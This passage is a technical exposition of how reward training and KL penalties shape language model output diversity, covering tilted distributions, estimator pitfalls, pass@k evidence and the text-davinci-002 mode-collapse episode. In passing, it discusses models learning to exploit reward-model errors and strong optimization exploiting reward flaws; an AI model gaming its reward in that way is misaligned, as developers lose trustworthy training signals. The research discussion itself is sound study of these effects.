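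Language models can make the same mistake. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that cannot identify a research paper's author and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author have usually checked, so once the name is in the text, the model treats it as probably right and bases later text on it. A larger model trained on more of the same text would still have this problem, because it does not come from a poor fit to the data. The problem shrinks when the prompt or the results of actions reveal the hidden fact. For example, if the prompt states the client's wishes, the model does not have to infer them from its own first step.

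Douglas and colleagues add a related problem about the model's future actions. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. A model learns from players who choose at random, and is then asked for the moves of a player who goes on to win. Only a quarter of the random players who start with a diamond win, against half of those who start with a heart, so the model starts with a heart two times out of three. Yet if it did start with a diamond, it would keep playing diamonds and win every time. The model predicts the first moves of winning random players well, but it would win more often if it always started with a diamond.

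Both problems arise because the model learned from other people's actions and never from the results of its own. Ortega and colleagues point out that simply adding the model's output to the training data would make matters worse by confirming its existing errors. Douglas and colleagues instead retrain the model on its own games together with their outcomes, and again ask for winning play. In the card game, each round of retraining doubles the odds that the model starts with a diamond, so the probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9. They prove that in the limit the model plays the best strategy.

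## What reward maximization concentrates on

In the card game that Douglas and colleagues studied, a model retrained on the outcomes of its own play ended up with a single winning strategy. Reward training also uses outcomes, but whether it ends in a single strategy depends on the rewards, the reference model and the exact quantity that developers maximize.

Suppose a model has three possible outputs for a math problem. The reference model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.60, solves the problem by a common method with probability 0.30, and solves it by a rare method with probability 0.10. An automatic check gives the wrong answer a reward of 0 and each solution a reward of 1, so the reference model's average reward is 0.40.

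### Reward alone

The simplest objective is the average reward, Σ q(x) R(x), where q(x) is the probability that the model produces output x and R(x) is that output's reward. This average cannot exceed the largest reward, and it equals the largest reward only if every output the model produces has that reward. The optimum therefore puts all probability on the highest-reward outputs.

Shifting probability between trajectories with equal scores doesn't change the expected reward. In the example, a model earns 1 whether it always uses the common method, always uses the rare one, or tosses a coin between them. If a reward model gives every output a slightly different score, the optimal model always produces the single best trajectory. If the reward is 0 or 1, millions of trajectories may tie for the highest score, and an optimal model's outputs can be very varied.

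A trained model may be narrow even when the objective allows variety. Khalifa and colleagues rewarded a language model with one point for any text that contained "Paris", no matter how many times the word appeared. An optimal model could therefore have kept almost all of its original variety, but the trained model wrote "Paris" as often as it could. Repetition makes it unlikely that any sample will miss the word, but the objective did not require it, so this narrowing came from the training procedure.

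### Reward with a reverse-KL penalty

If p₀(x) is the reference model's probability for output x, the usual RLHF objective is

J(q) = Σ q(x) R(x) − β Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p₀(x)]

The second sum is the reverse KL, KL(q‖p₀). Since R(x) equals β log exp(R(x)/β), the two sums can be combined:

J(q) = −β Σ q(x) log [q(x) / (p₀(x) exp(R(x)/β))]

The expression in the inner brackets weights each output's original probability by its reward. These weights do not add up to one, so we divide them by their sum, Z. The result is the tilted distribution:

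p_β(x) = p₀(x) exp(R(x)/β) / Z

Substituting it into the objective gives

J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q‖p_β)

The first term does not depend on the model, so maximizing the objective is the same as minimizing the reverse KL from the model to the tilted distribution. The best possible model is the tilted distribution itself. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof and notes that the result was already known in research that treats control as statistical inference.

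In the example with β = 0.5, the weight of each correct solution grows by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4. After rescaling, the probabilities are about 0.17 for the wrong answer, 0.62 for the common method and 0.21 for the rare one. The table compares this model with some alternatives.

| Model | Wrong / common / rare | Average reward | KL to reference | Objective | KL to tilted distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
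| Reference | 0.60 / 0.30 / 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Common method only | 0 / 1 / 0 | 1 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Even split | 0 / 0.50 / 0.50 | 1 | 1.06 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Split 3:1 | 0 / 0.75 / 0.25 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Tilted distribution | 0.17 / 0.62 / 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0 |

In every row, the objective is 0.63 minus half the last column. The single-mode model, which uses only one method, is always right, but it ranks last even though this is a reverse-KL objective. It has moved so far from the reference that its score is no better than the untrained model's.

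Reward training does not always reduce entropy. Entropy rises from 1.30 bits in the reference model to 1.33 bits in the tilted distribution because training moves probability away from the most common output, which was wrong. With a much smaller beta, the wrong answer has almost no probability and the entropy falls to 0.81 bits.

### What sets beta in practice

Developers sometimes adjust beta during training. Lambert explains in his lecture that the first RLHF experiments on language models used a target for the KL from the reference model. After each step, a controller raised beta by up to 2% if the KL was above the target and lowered it by up to 2% if the KL was below. Runs with different random seeds then ended up about equally far from the reference model, which made them easier to compare.

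Training can behave as if it had the penalty even in recipes that leave it out. Proximal policy optimization, the standard algorithm for RLHF, limits how far each update can move the model. In an idealized version, each update maximizes the reward minus 5 times the reverse KL from the current model. One update then multiplies every probability by exp(R(x)/5) before rescaling, so ten updates multiply it by exp(2R(x)), which gives the tilted distribution for β = 0.5. A hundred updates give the one for β = 0.05.

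On this idealized account, stopping early has the same effect as a stronger penalty. Consistent with this, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a paper on the safety of models that predict text, reports that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a given KL distance. In one comparison it cites, the penalty increased the reward used in training at the same KL, but not the reward developers cared about.

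### Ties keep their old proportions

The effect of tilting is easiest to see by comparing two outputs, because Z cancels:

p_β(x) / p_β(y) = [p₀(x) / p₀(y)] × exp([R(x) − R(y)] / β)

If the two rewards are equal, the last factor is one, so the common method stays three times as probable as the rare one at every positive value of beta. Even as beta approaches zero, the model uses the common method 75% of the time and the rare one 25%. When beta is exactly zero, there is no penalty, and any split is equally good.

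GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that when correct answers earn equal rewards, training never favors one that was less probable under the reference model. They confirmed this in a simulation where one correct answer was 15 times as probable as another both before and after training. Lowering β leaves this ratio unchanged, but an entropy bonus reduces it, according to their more general formula. With a bonus of strength η, the optimum raises the reference probabilities to the power β/(β + η), which brings them closer together. When β and η are equal, a 3:1 ratio shrinks to about 1.7:1.

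Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, go further and conclude that correct reasoning the reference model seldom produces remains "effectively inaccessible". The formula alone does not support this, because the rare method's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.25 even though its share of correct answers stays the same. The increase can be far larger on hard problems. If the reference model is right only once in a thousand attempts, the optimum can make every correct trajectory up to a thousand times as probable. Lee and colleagues also rely on a theorem that training cannot reinforce an answer too rare to appear among the model's sampled attempts. This can keep the model from reaching the tilted distribution, even if that distribution makes the rare answer common.

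The rule about ties applies to individual trajectories, not to methods. Suppose a model tries method A three times as often as method B, but A works half the time and B always works. The ratio of A's successes to B's is then only 3 to 2, so the optimum for a small beta uses A 60% of the time instead of 75%. Reward training can therefore shift a model toward a more reliable method even if every correct answer earns the same reward.

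### Near-ties do not

Now suppose that the rare method earns 1.1, perhaps because the reward model scores its style slightly higher. The value of β determines whether this higher reward outweighs the method's lower reference probability. The two methods are equally probable when β ln 3 equals the reward difference of 0.1, which gives a β of about 0.091. Below that, the rare method is more probable.

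| Beta | Wrong / common / rare, both solutions earn 1 | Wrong / common / rare, rare solution earns 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 / 0.62 / 0.21 | 0.16 / 0.60 / 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 / 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.00 / 0.52 / 0.48 |
| 0.05 | 0.00 / 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.00 / 0.29 / 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 0.00 / 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.00 / 0.0001 / 0.9999 |

At a beta of 0.01, the rare method is about 7,300 times as probable as the common one. A reward difference of 0.1 has turned a varied optimum into one that almost always gives the same output, and it would do so even if the difference were only noise in the reward model.

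GX-Chen and colleagues tested the crossover in a simulation with 100 possible outputs. The more familiar of two good outputs had a reward of 0.75, and the less familiar one had a reward of 1. The formula predicted that the two would be equally likely at a beta of about 0.132. In the simulation, the familiar output was more likely than the other at 0.15 and less likely at 0.10.

The same arithmetic applies to the corpus in which half the writers pursue aim A and half pursue aim B. Suppose developers give one point to any text with at least eight steps of the same kind. With a small beta, the optimum drops the muddled texts and keeps equal numbers of texts directed at A and at B. Each text is consistent, but the model still has no single aim. If texts directed at A score a tenth of a point higher, then at a beta of 0.01 they become about 22,000 times as common as texts directed at B. The model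 then has one aim on this prompt, although the developers may not have intended to reward it.

### When a narrow model is the correct solution

GX-Chen and colleagues show that the loss of variety in reward training, often described as a failure of optimization, can be optimal for the objective that developers set. They call an optimum "multimodal" if it gives every high-reward output a high probability, and they identify two common situations in which the optimum is not multimodal.

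In one situation, rewards vary and the penalty is weak. They describe 0.001 as a commonly used value of beta. At that value, if two outputs were equally probable before training, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. In the other situation, all correct answers earn the same reward, but the reference model strongly prefers one of them. The optimum preserves that preference whatever beta is. More computing power, better data or a perfect optimizer would only bring the model closer to the narrow optimum.

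This explains narrowing better when rewards differ than when they are equal, because with equal rewards the optimum is no narrower among correct answers than the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of one for either number. Across several values of beta and several random seeds, the model ended up giving only one number in all but one of the runs, usually 1, which the base model already preferred.

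The tilted distribution can explain a preference for 1 only as strong as the base model's. If a run settled on 2, or if the base model gave both numbers reasonably often, training narrowed the model further than its objective required. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for a narrow optimum than it first appears, though it does show that equal rewards don't preserve variety. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a small change to the rewards, which prevented most of the narrowing.

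### Reward with a forward-KL penalty

If reverse KL is the mode-seeking direction, it might seem that developers could preserve variety by using forward KL for the penalty. The objective becomes

Σ q(x) R(x) − β KL(p₀‖q)

and its optimum is

q(x) = β p₀(x) / (Λ − R(x))

where Λ is a number larger than any of the rewards, set so that the probabilities add up to one. The formula holds as long as the reference model can already produce a best-scoring output. In the example with β = 0.5, Λ is about 1.26 and the probabilities are 0.24, 0.57 and 0.19. This is close to the result with the reverse-KL penalty, and the two solutions again have a ratio of 3:1. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that equal rewards preserve the reference ratio under either penalty.

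The two penalties differ more when beta is small. At a beta of 0.01, the wrong answer keeps a probability of 0.6% with the forward-KL penalty and almost none with the reverse-KL penalty. If the rare method earns 1.1, it becomes about 32 times as probable as the common one with the forward-KL penalty and 7,300 times as probable with the reverse-KL penalty. The forward-KL penalty thus makes concentration less extreme, but it also removes bad outputs less thoroughly. This fits Lee and colleagues' complaint that forward-KL penalties often leave probability on outputs unrelated to the reward.

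Even so, training with this objective does not minimize a forward KL to any fixed target. The reason lies in how the objective changes when the model makes an output x slightly more probable. The rate of change is R(x) + β p₀(x)/q(x). If the model were instead minimizing k times the forward KL from some target h, the rate would be k h(x)/q(x). The two rates may differ by a constant c, because the probabilities must always add up to one. Setting them equal on that basis gives

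k h(x) = β p₀(x) + [R(x) − c] q(x)

The model's own probability q(x) appears on the right, so the supposed target changes whenever the model changes, except in the trivial case where all the rewards are equal. This happens because the objective averages the penalty over the reference model's samples but averages the reward over samples from the model in training.

To minimize the forward KL to the tilted distribution, developers would have to sample from that distribution and train on the samples with the ordinary likelihood loss. They can approximate this with rejection sampling. In the example, if they sample from the reference model and keep only the correct answers, three quarters of the remaining texts use the common method. As beta approaches zero, the optimum of the reverse-KL objective approaches the distribution of these filtered texts. Likelihood training on filtered data and reward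 training can therefore have the same target.

Only a reverse-KL penalty excludes outputs that the reference model never produces. If a fourth output had a reference probability of zero and a reward of 2, the forward-KL optimum at β = 0.5 would give it 65% of the probability. In practice, language models give almost every output some tiny probability, and the output would first have to come up in training.

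### Many programs do not compute the penalty they name

Tang and Munos (2025) found in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that some widely used training code does not apply the intended reverse-KL penalty. The code cannot sum the KL over all possible texts, so it estimates the KL from samples. The simplest estimate is log[q(x)/p₀(x)]. A popular alternative adds p₀(x)/q(x) − 1, which makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average.

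Both estimates give the right KL on average, but their gradients can be wrong. The model affects the KL through both the value of the logarithm and which outputs it samples. If the program differentiates the estimate directly, it misses the second effect. For the simple estimate, the average gradient is then zero, so the penalty adds noise but does not restrain the model. For the less noisy estimate, the average gradient is that of the forward KL, KL(p₀‖q). The pseudocode for GRPO, a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, uses this version. In small simulations, Tang and Munos confirmed that it leads to the optimum for a forward-KL penalty, not to the tilted distribution.

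For whole texts, the match with forward KL is only approximate, because the program compares the two models token by token on text that the model in training wrote. The program can either subtract the KL estimate from the reward or add it to the loss and differentiate it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared four versions on language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, trained on math problems.

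| Estimate | Where the program uses it | Correct reverse-KL gradient on average? | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | In the reward | Yes | Stable |
| Simple | In the loss | No, it is zero | Unstable |
| Less noisy | In the reward | No | Collapsed |
| Less noisy | In the loss | No | Stable |

The version with the correct gradient also produced the best models, both on math and on science questions outside the training data. Its gradient is correct only if the samples come from the current model. Large training systems often use samples from a slightly older copy, and then none of the four versions gives the exact gradient.

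Reinforcement learning therefore minimizes reverse KL only when developers maximize reward minus a reverse-KL penalty and their program computes the gradient correctly. It does not do so when they maximize reward alone, because average reward is not a divergence from any fixed target, or when they use a forward-KL penalty. With the reverse-KL penalty, the target is the tilted distribution, which may have several modes, so the model need not end up with just one.

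### Updating a prior or choosing the best action

The tilted distribution has the form of a Bayesian posterior, with the reference model as the prior and exp(R(x)/β) as the likelihood of some evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* credits this reading of the penalty to Tomek Korbak and colleagues. A strong penalty gives the evidence little weight, so the update is modest, while a very weak penalty makes the evidence almost conclusive.

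In the example, subtracting 1 from all the rewards leaves the tilted distribution unchanged and gives the correct answers a likelihood of 1 and the wrong answer a likelihood of exp(−2), or about 0.135, at β = 0.5. Sampling from the reference model and keeping every correct answer and a random 13.5% of the wrong ones therefore produces the tilted distribution. Reward training with a suitable penalty makes the model sample from that distribution directly.

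Korbak, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, takes this to show that the penalty is more than a technical fix. Without it, he argues, a language model would collapse onto a few high-scoring texts even if it explored perfectly, because "the optimal policy itself is the problem". He would not want a model to produce only one text, even the best one. He also points to methods outside reinforcement learning that minimize a forward KL to a similar target and work about as well. He thinks RLHF works because it matches a distribution. His argument is strongest for rewards with a unique maximum, but the model in the Paris experiment collapsed even though there were countless varied optima.

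Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, agrees with much of the analysis but thinks developers should often aim for a model with no randomness, which gives the answer that looks best given what it knows. If users want ten different answers, he thinks the reward should favor answers that differ from the earlier ones. He considers staying close to web text an odd way to get variety, since nothing guarantees that the web has the right amount. He values the penalty mainly because it keeps the model exploring and slows its changes, which leaves time to update the reward model before the language model learns to exploit its errors.

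Evan Hubinger, the lead author of *Conditioning Predictive Models*, disagrees. He thinks it is important that the trained model corresponds to a conditional of the original, meaning the original distribution restricted to outputs that meet some condition. He doubts that people will ever be able to give good enough feedback on a task as complex as telling the truth. Without such feedback, strong optimization would exploit the flaws in the reward, and staying close to existing data offers some protection. He adds that staying close to the data is also a principled choice if the aim is a model that predicts the world well.

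Korbak makes a similar point about the reward model. Web text may already reflect human preferences fairly well, so training may only have to adjust what the model learned from it. The reward model then only needs to be accurate on text that resembles web text, which is easier than judging every possible text.

The mathematics does not settle this dispute, because the tilted distribution is the optimum on either reading. The size of β matters more. At β = 1, a reward equal to the log probability that a text is inoffensive gives exactly the original model's distribution over inoffensive texts, which is what Hubinger wants to preserve. At β = 0.02, the same reward has the weight of 50 independent judges giving the same verdict. At β = 0.001, it has the weight of 1,000 judges, and a small error in the reward can outweigh almost anything in the prior. A model trained that way is formally still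 a posterior, but it behaves much more like Christiano's maximizer and lacks the protection Hubinger is looking for.

### When results depend on luck

The discussion so far assumes that the model writes the whole trajectory. When a commenter asked about models that use search engines or talk to people, Korbak replied that such a model has a separate distribution over actions for every situation, and that each would probably collapse to the single best action. He added that this is arguably what one wants from reinforcement learning. He saw the remaining disagreement as philosophical, about whether a language model should be a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts.

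The mathematics also differs, because the tilted distribution now includes events that the model does not control. Suppose the reference model chooses equally often between a safe action that always earns a reward of 0.5 and a gamble that earns 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. With β = 0.1, tilting multiplies the weight of a safe trajectory by exp(5), or about 148, and the weight of a winning gamble by exp(10), or about 22,000. About 94% of the tilted distribution then consists of trajectories that start with the gamble, and the gamble wins in nearly all of them.

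No model can match this distribution, because no choice of actions makes the gamble pay off more often. The two directions of KL therefore lead to very different models. Likelihood training on samples from the tilted distribution, which minimizes forward KL, yields a model that gambles 94% of the time and earns about 0.13 on average. Korbak calls this an optimism bias, since the agent acts as if it will always be lucky. The same error made Douglas and colleagues' model start with a heart when asked to play like a winner.

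Reward training with a reverse-KL penalty averages each action's reward over chance outcomes before comparing the actions. The chance of winning the gamble is the same for the reference model and the trained one, so it cancels out of the penalty. The optimal model then weights each action by the exponential of its average reward divided by beta, which is exp(5) for the safe action and exp(1) for the gamble. It chooses the safe action 98% of the time and gets an average reward of about 0.49. Even a network of unlimited capacity would face this difference between the two directions of KL, because the environment fixes the odds of the gamble and so keeps the network from matching the target.

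## How much narrower models become, and why

The tilted distribution shows how narrow a perfectly trained model would be. Real training stops short of that optimum, and most reward-trained models have also gone through supervised fine-tuning, so researchers have to measure how narrow these models are. They sample many outputs for one prompt and compare the whole texts, only the answers, or the methods used to solve the problem.

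### Similar texts

Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that RLHF made a model's outputs more alike, both for a single prompt and across prompts (recounted in Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*). Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured similarity on a much larger scale in *Artificial Hivemind*. They had 25 large models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each at temperature 1. They scored the similarity of each pair of answers with an embedding model, which turns texts with similar content into similar vectors. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about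 success and wealth.

A score of 0.8 is hard to interpret, because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore looked at pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the similarity does come from repeated ideas. Neither study collected human answers to the same requests, and people might repeat one another too.

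Schaeffer and colleagues also counted ideas directly, without relying on a similarity score. They asked 15 recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

None of these figures compares the same model before and after training, so they don't measure what training did. Outsiders can make that comparison only when developers release the earlier versions, which mostly limits them to small open models. Karouzos and colleagues used Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 billion parameters and public checkpoints from every stage of training. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The distance fell from 0.32 in the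 base model to 0.12 and 0.11 in two fully trained versions.

On a story-writing task, one of the trained versions told more similar stories in more varied words. A measure of variety in word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the distance in content between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. An automated judge still preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

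Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct outputs, less than 10% of the drop in variety remained on one set of programming problems. The share was 57% to 64% on math problems and 83% on instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit.

### Favorite answers

A request for a random number is a cleaner test because no answer is better than another. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) compared 15 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models by adding up the probabilities each model gives to the usual ways of writing each number, instead of sampling. In every pair, the tuned model was further from uniform than the base model. The table shows five of the pairs, for a random number from 1 to 30. The distance is the share of probability that would have to move to make all the numbers equally likely, with a maximum of 0.967.

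| Model | Distance, base | Distance, tuned | Favorite, base | Favorite, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |

The tuned Gemma model picks 17 more than 99.9% of the time, although its base version picks it slightly less often than chance. The base version of Qwen3 1.7B gives 17 a probability of 0.18, but the tuned version almost never picks 17 and gives 15 a probability of 0.993. If all numbers had earned equal rewards, the tilted distribution would have kept the base model's preferences, so in that case it cannot explain these reversals. Ansari's pairs of base and tuned models do not separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of reward training, so either could be responsible.

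Some of the habits look human. In surveys that Ansari cites, 28% of 1,770 people chose 7 when asked for a digit. Like people, tuned models avoid the ends of the range. They also avoid multiples of ten, unlike the base models.

A model that picks one number too often can do the same with another number when the first is ruled out. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that one model chose 42 in 78% of requests for a number from 1 to 100. When the prompt ruled out 42, it chose 37 in 52% of cases. It also called heads in 85% of coin flips.

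*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) provides some evidence about the cause by comparing the base version of Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions, one of which had supervised fine-tuning but no preference or reward training. The tuned versions were roughly ten times as far from random as the base model, and they commonly overproduced 7. The base model also chose 7 most often, so in this case the favorite carried over.

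### Solutions to problems

For problems with checkable answers, researchers mostly measure narrowing with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time, and after reward training it always solves six of them and never solves the other four. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 60%. With 100 attempts, however, the base model has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of solving any given problem at least once, while the trained model still solves 60% of them.

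In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues found that reward-trained models did better than base models with few attempts, but base models often caught up when both had many. The base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used, and the range of problems the trained models could solve often shrank as training continued. Six popular algorithms gave similar results. Yue and colleagues concluded that reward training made the base model's existing abilities more reliable, whereas distillation from a stronger model could add new ones.

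The shrinking is odd because the objective does not require it. With rewards of 0 and 1, the tilted distribution makes a correct answer more probable on every problem that the reference model sometimes solves and sometimes gets wrong, so pass@k should rise for every k. If it falls on the training problems, training has not reached the tilted distribution. On new problems, it may also fall because what the model learned does not carry over.

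Later studies found that the result depends on how developers train:

- *Longer training.* In a study called ProRL, which *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites as the main evidence on the other side, prolonged reward training solved some problems that the base model had failed despite extensive sampling.
- *The starting point.* In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reward training after supervised fine-tuning raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32. Reward training applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both.
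- *The choice of problems.* *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) grouped training problems by how many of eight attempts succeeded. Training only on those with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's, while training on easier problems could lower it.

The overtraining study also reports that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing all of its first 256 attempts, and then a 23% chance of solving it at least once in the next 256 without any training. The rise in pass@256 over the whole benchmark does not have this weakness, because it does not depend on selecting problems the base model failed.

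*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests that RLVR is most likely to make a model lose the ability to solve problems that the base model usually gets wrong but can solve with enough attempts.

In one recent experiment, most of the improvement from reward training did not require most of the narrowing. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compares Qwen3-4B-Base with a GRPO-trained version of it on 120 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. Reward training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. It also reduced the average number of different openings among 16 answers from 15.6 to 3.2, because the trained model nearly always began by saying that it had a problem to solve. In a second test, the base model wrote the answers, and its top token was replaced with the trained model's only where the two differed. Replacing about 4% of the tokens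 in this way recovered 90.5% of the gain, with more variety and a higher pass@256 than the trained model had.

Pass@k is a limited measure of variety, because a model that always solves a problem by the same method still has a perfect pass@k. *Primitives and Paths* (2026), which reviews this debate, also warns against treating a high-k pass rate as a perfect measure of what a base model can do.

Majority voting can also reveal variety, because it helps only if a model's errors differ from one attempt to the next. Karouzos and colleagues took the most common of 16 answers to each question in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. This raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points, but it raised the accuracy of Olmo 3 Think, the version trained to reason at length, by only 0.4. Think was already right 93% of the time, so it had little room to improve. On TruthfulQA, whose questions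 are designed to elicit popular misconceptions, voting made every model do worse, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

### Which stage of training is responsible

Karouzos and colleagues also measured how much variety each stage of training removed. The table gives the change in average distance between answers at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
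|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In both fully trained versions, supervised fine-tuning removed the most variety and reinforcement learning changed little. This is what we would expect from training with forward KL on a narrow dataset. Think learned from about 2.3 million examples from only two teacher models, so there was little variety in the data for it to cover. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and then learned from a wider range of sources, which restored some of the variety.

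The results in the table do not entirely rule out reward training as a cause of narrowing. One of Think's teachers, DeepSeek-R1, had gone through large-scale reinforcement learning, so Think may have copied some narrowness that reward training had produced in the teacher. RL-Zero, which skipped the other two stages, kept nearly all its variety but also improved little. Its variants solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 56% for the base model.

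Results from other models differ. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) follows Mistral 7B through supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, and sorts ten answers to each question into groups of similar ones. The average number of groups fell from 9.28 to 8.63 after supervised fine-tuning and to 8.01 after DPO, so the two stages reduced it by about the same amount. In August 2026, *Is Convergence Inevitable?* said it was still unclear where in training the narrowing begins.

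### The case of text-davinci-002

People can easily attribute narrowness to reinforcement learning when it has another source, as an early mistake about OpenAI's text-davinci-002 shows. In 2022, janus, the writer behind the simulator picture, described the model's odd behavior in *Mysteries of mode collapse*. When asked whether bugs are real, the model gave nearly the same reply every time, even at temperature 1, and often assigned the next token a probability above 99%. When asked for a random number up to 100, it strongly favored 97, while an older base model, davinci, only slightly favored 42.

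janus argued that this was more than a low temperature. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text soon fell apart. The replies also recovered from interference. janus changed words partway through an answer and let the model continue, and it often returned to the same closing thought, that individuals must decide for themselves whether bugs are real. To janus, this looked more like a coherent, goal-directed agent than a simulator.

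In the post's original title, janus attributed the model's behavior to RLHF. janus then learned from several sources that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, and added a correction to the top of the post. In the correction, janus wrote that nobody had objected during several months of discussing the model's behavior "due to RLHF" with dozens of people. OpenAI later revealed that it had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples.

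Other researchers then compared text-davinci-002 with its base model and with text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. The RLHF model did not share the preference for 97. Across a few prompts, no model consistently had the lowest entropy, and on some prompts the base model had the lowest. The researchers knew of no strong argument that RLHF should cause more collapse than fine-tuning.

Their test was small and measured the entropy of short answers. One critic replied that a model can vary its wording and still end every story the same way, which token-level entropy would miss. Stories from Olmo 3 later showed this combination of varied wording and similar content. OpenAI's report on GPT-4, published soon after the comparison, also showed that the RLHF model's probabilities were less reliable than the base model's.

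The correction therefore rules out one training algorithm as the cause of the narrowing, but it doesn't rule out selecting text by its score. Fine-tuning on highly rated samples is likelihood training, but the ratings have already narrowed its target. As the example with the common and rare methods showed, it can have the same target as reward training with a small beta.

### How equal answers become unequal

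In that example, the reference model's probabilities were 0.60 for the wrong answer, 0.30 for the common method and 0.10 for the rare one. The optimum preserved the 3:1 ratio between the two methods, but the usual training algorithms do not.

These algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, belong to a family called policy gradient. They sample outputs from the model and adjust the raw scores behind its probabilities. If each output has its own adjustable score, then a basic policy-gradient step changes the score of output x, on average, in proportion to

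q(x) × [R(x) − average reward]

The factor q(x) appears because the algorithm can reinforce only what the model produces. The average reward starts at 0.40, so the common method's score initially rises at a rate of 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18, and the rare method's at 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06. Both methods are correct, but the common one's score rises three times as fast because the model produces it three times as often. The table shows the result if the steps are small and there is no penalty.

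| Accuracy | Wrong / common / rare | Common to rare | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.60 / 0.30 / 0.10 | 3:1 | 1.30 bits |
| 90% | 0.10 / 0.80 / 0.10 | 8:1 | 0.92 bits |
| 99% | 0.01 / 0.95 / 0.04 | 24:1 | 0.32 bits |

By the end of training, the rare method is less probable than it was at the start, although it was right every time. A model that reached 99% accuracy while keeping the ratio at 3:1 would have an entropy of 0.88 bits. The model had to lose some entropy to score better, because it had to drop its wrong answers, but most of the loss did nothing to improve the score. The idealized updates described earlier, which multiply each probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, would have kept the ratio. Real networks fall between these two cases, because their outputs share weights and a change to one affects the others.

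Chance can also make a model favor one of two answers that start out equal. Suppose a model chooses between A and B with equal probability, and both always earn a reward of 1. At each step, the program samples one answer, raises its score by one minus its probability, and lowers the other answer's score by the same amount. If the first sample is A, the probability of A rises to 0.73. The next sample is A with probability 0.73, which raises A's probability to 0.82, or B with probability 0.27, which lowers A's probability to 0.39.

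On average, the gap between the scores doesn't change, so training doesn't favor A, but it doesn't restore an even split either. As one answer becomes more likely, the model rarely samples the other, which leaves few chances to correct the imbalance. The model is then increasingly likely to end up giving almost always the same answer. The average forward KL from an even split to the model rises from 0 to 0.12 nats after one step and 0.20 after two.

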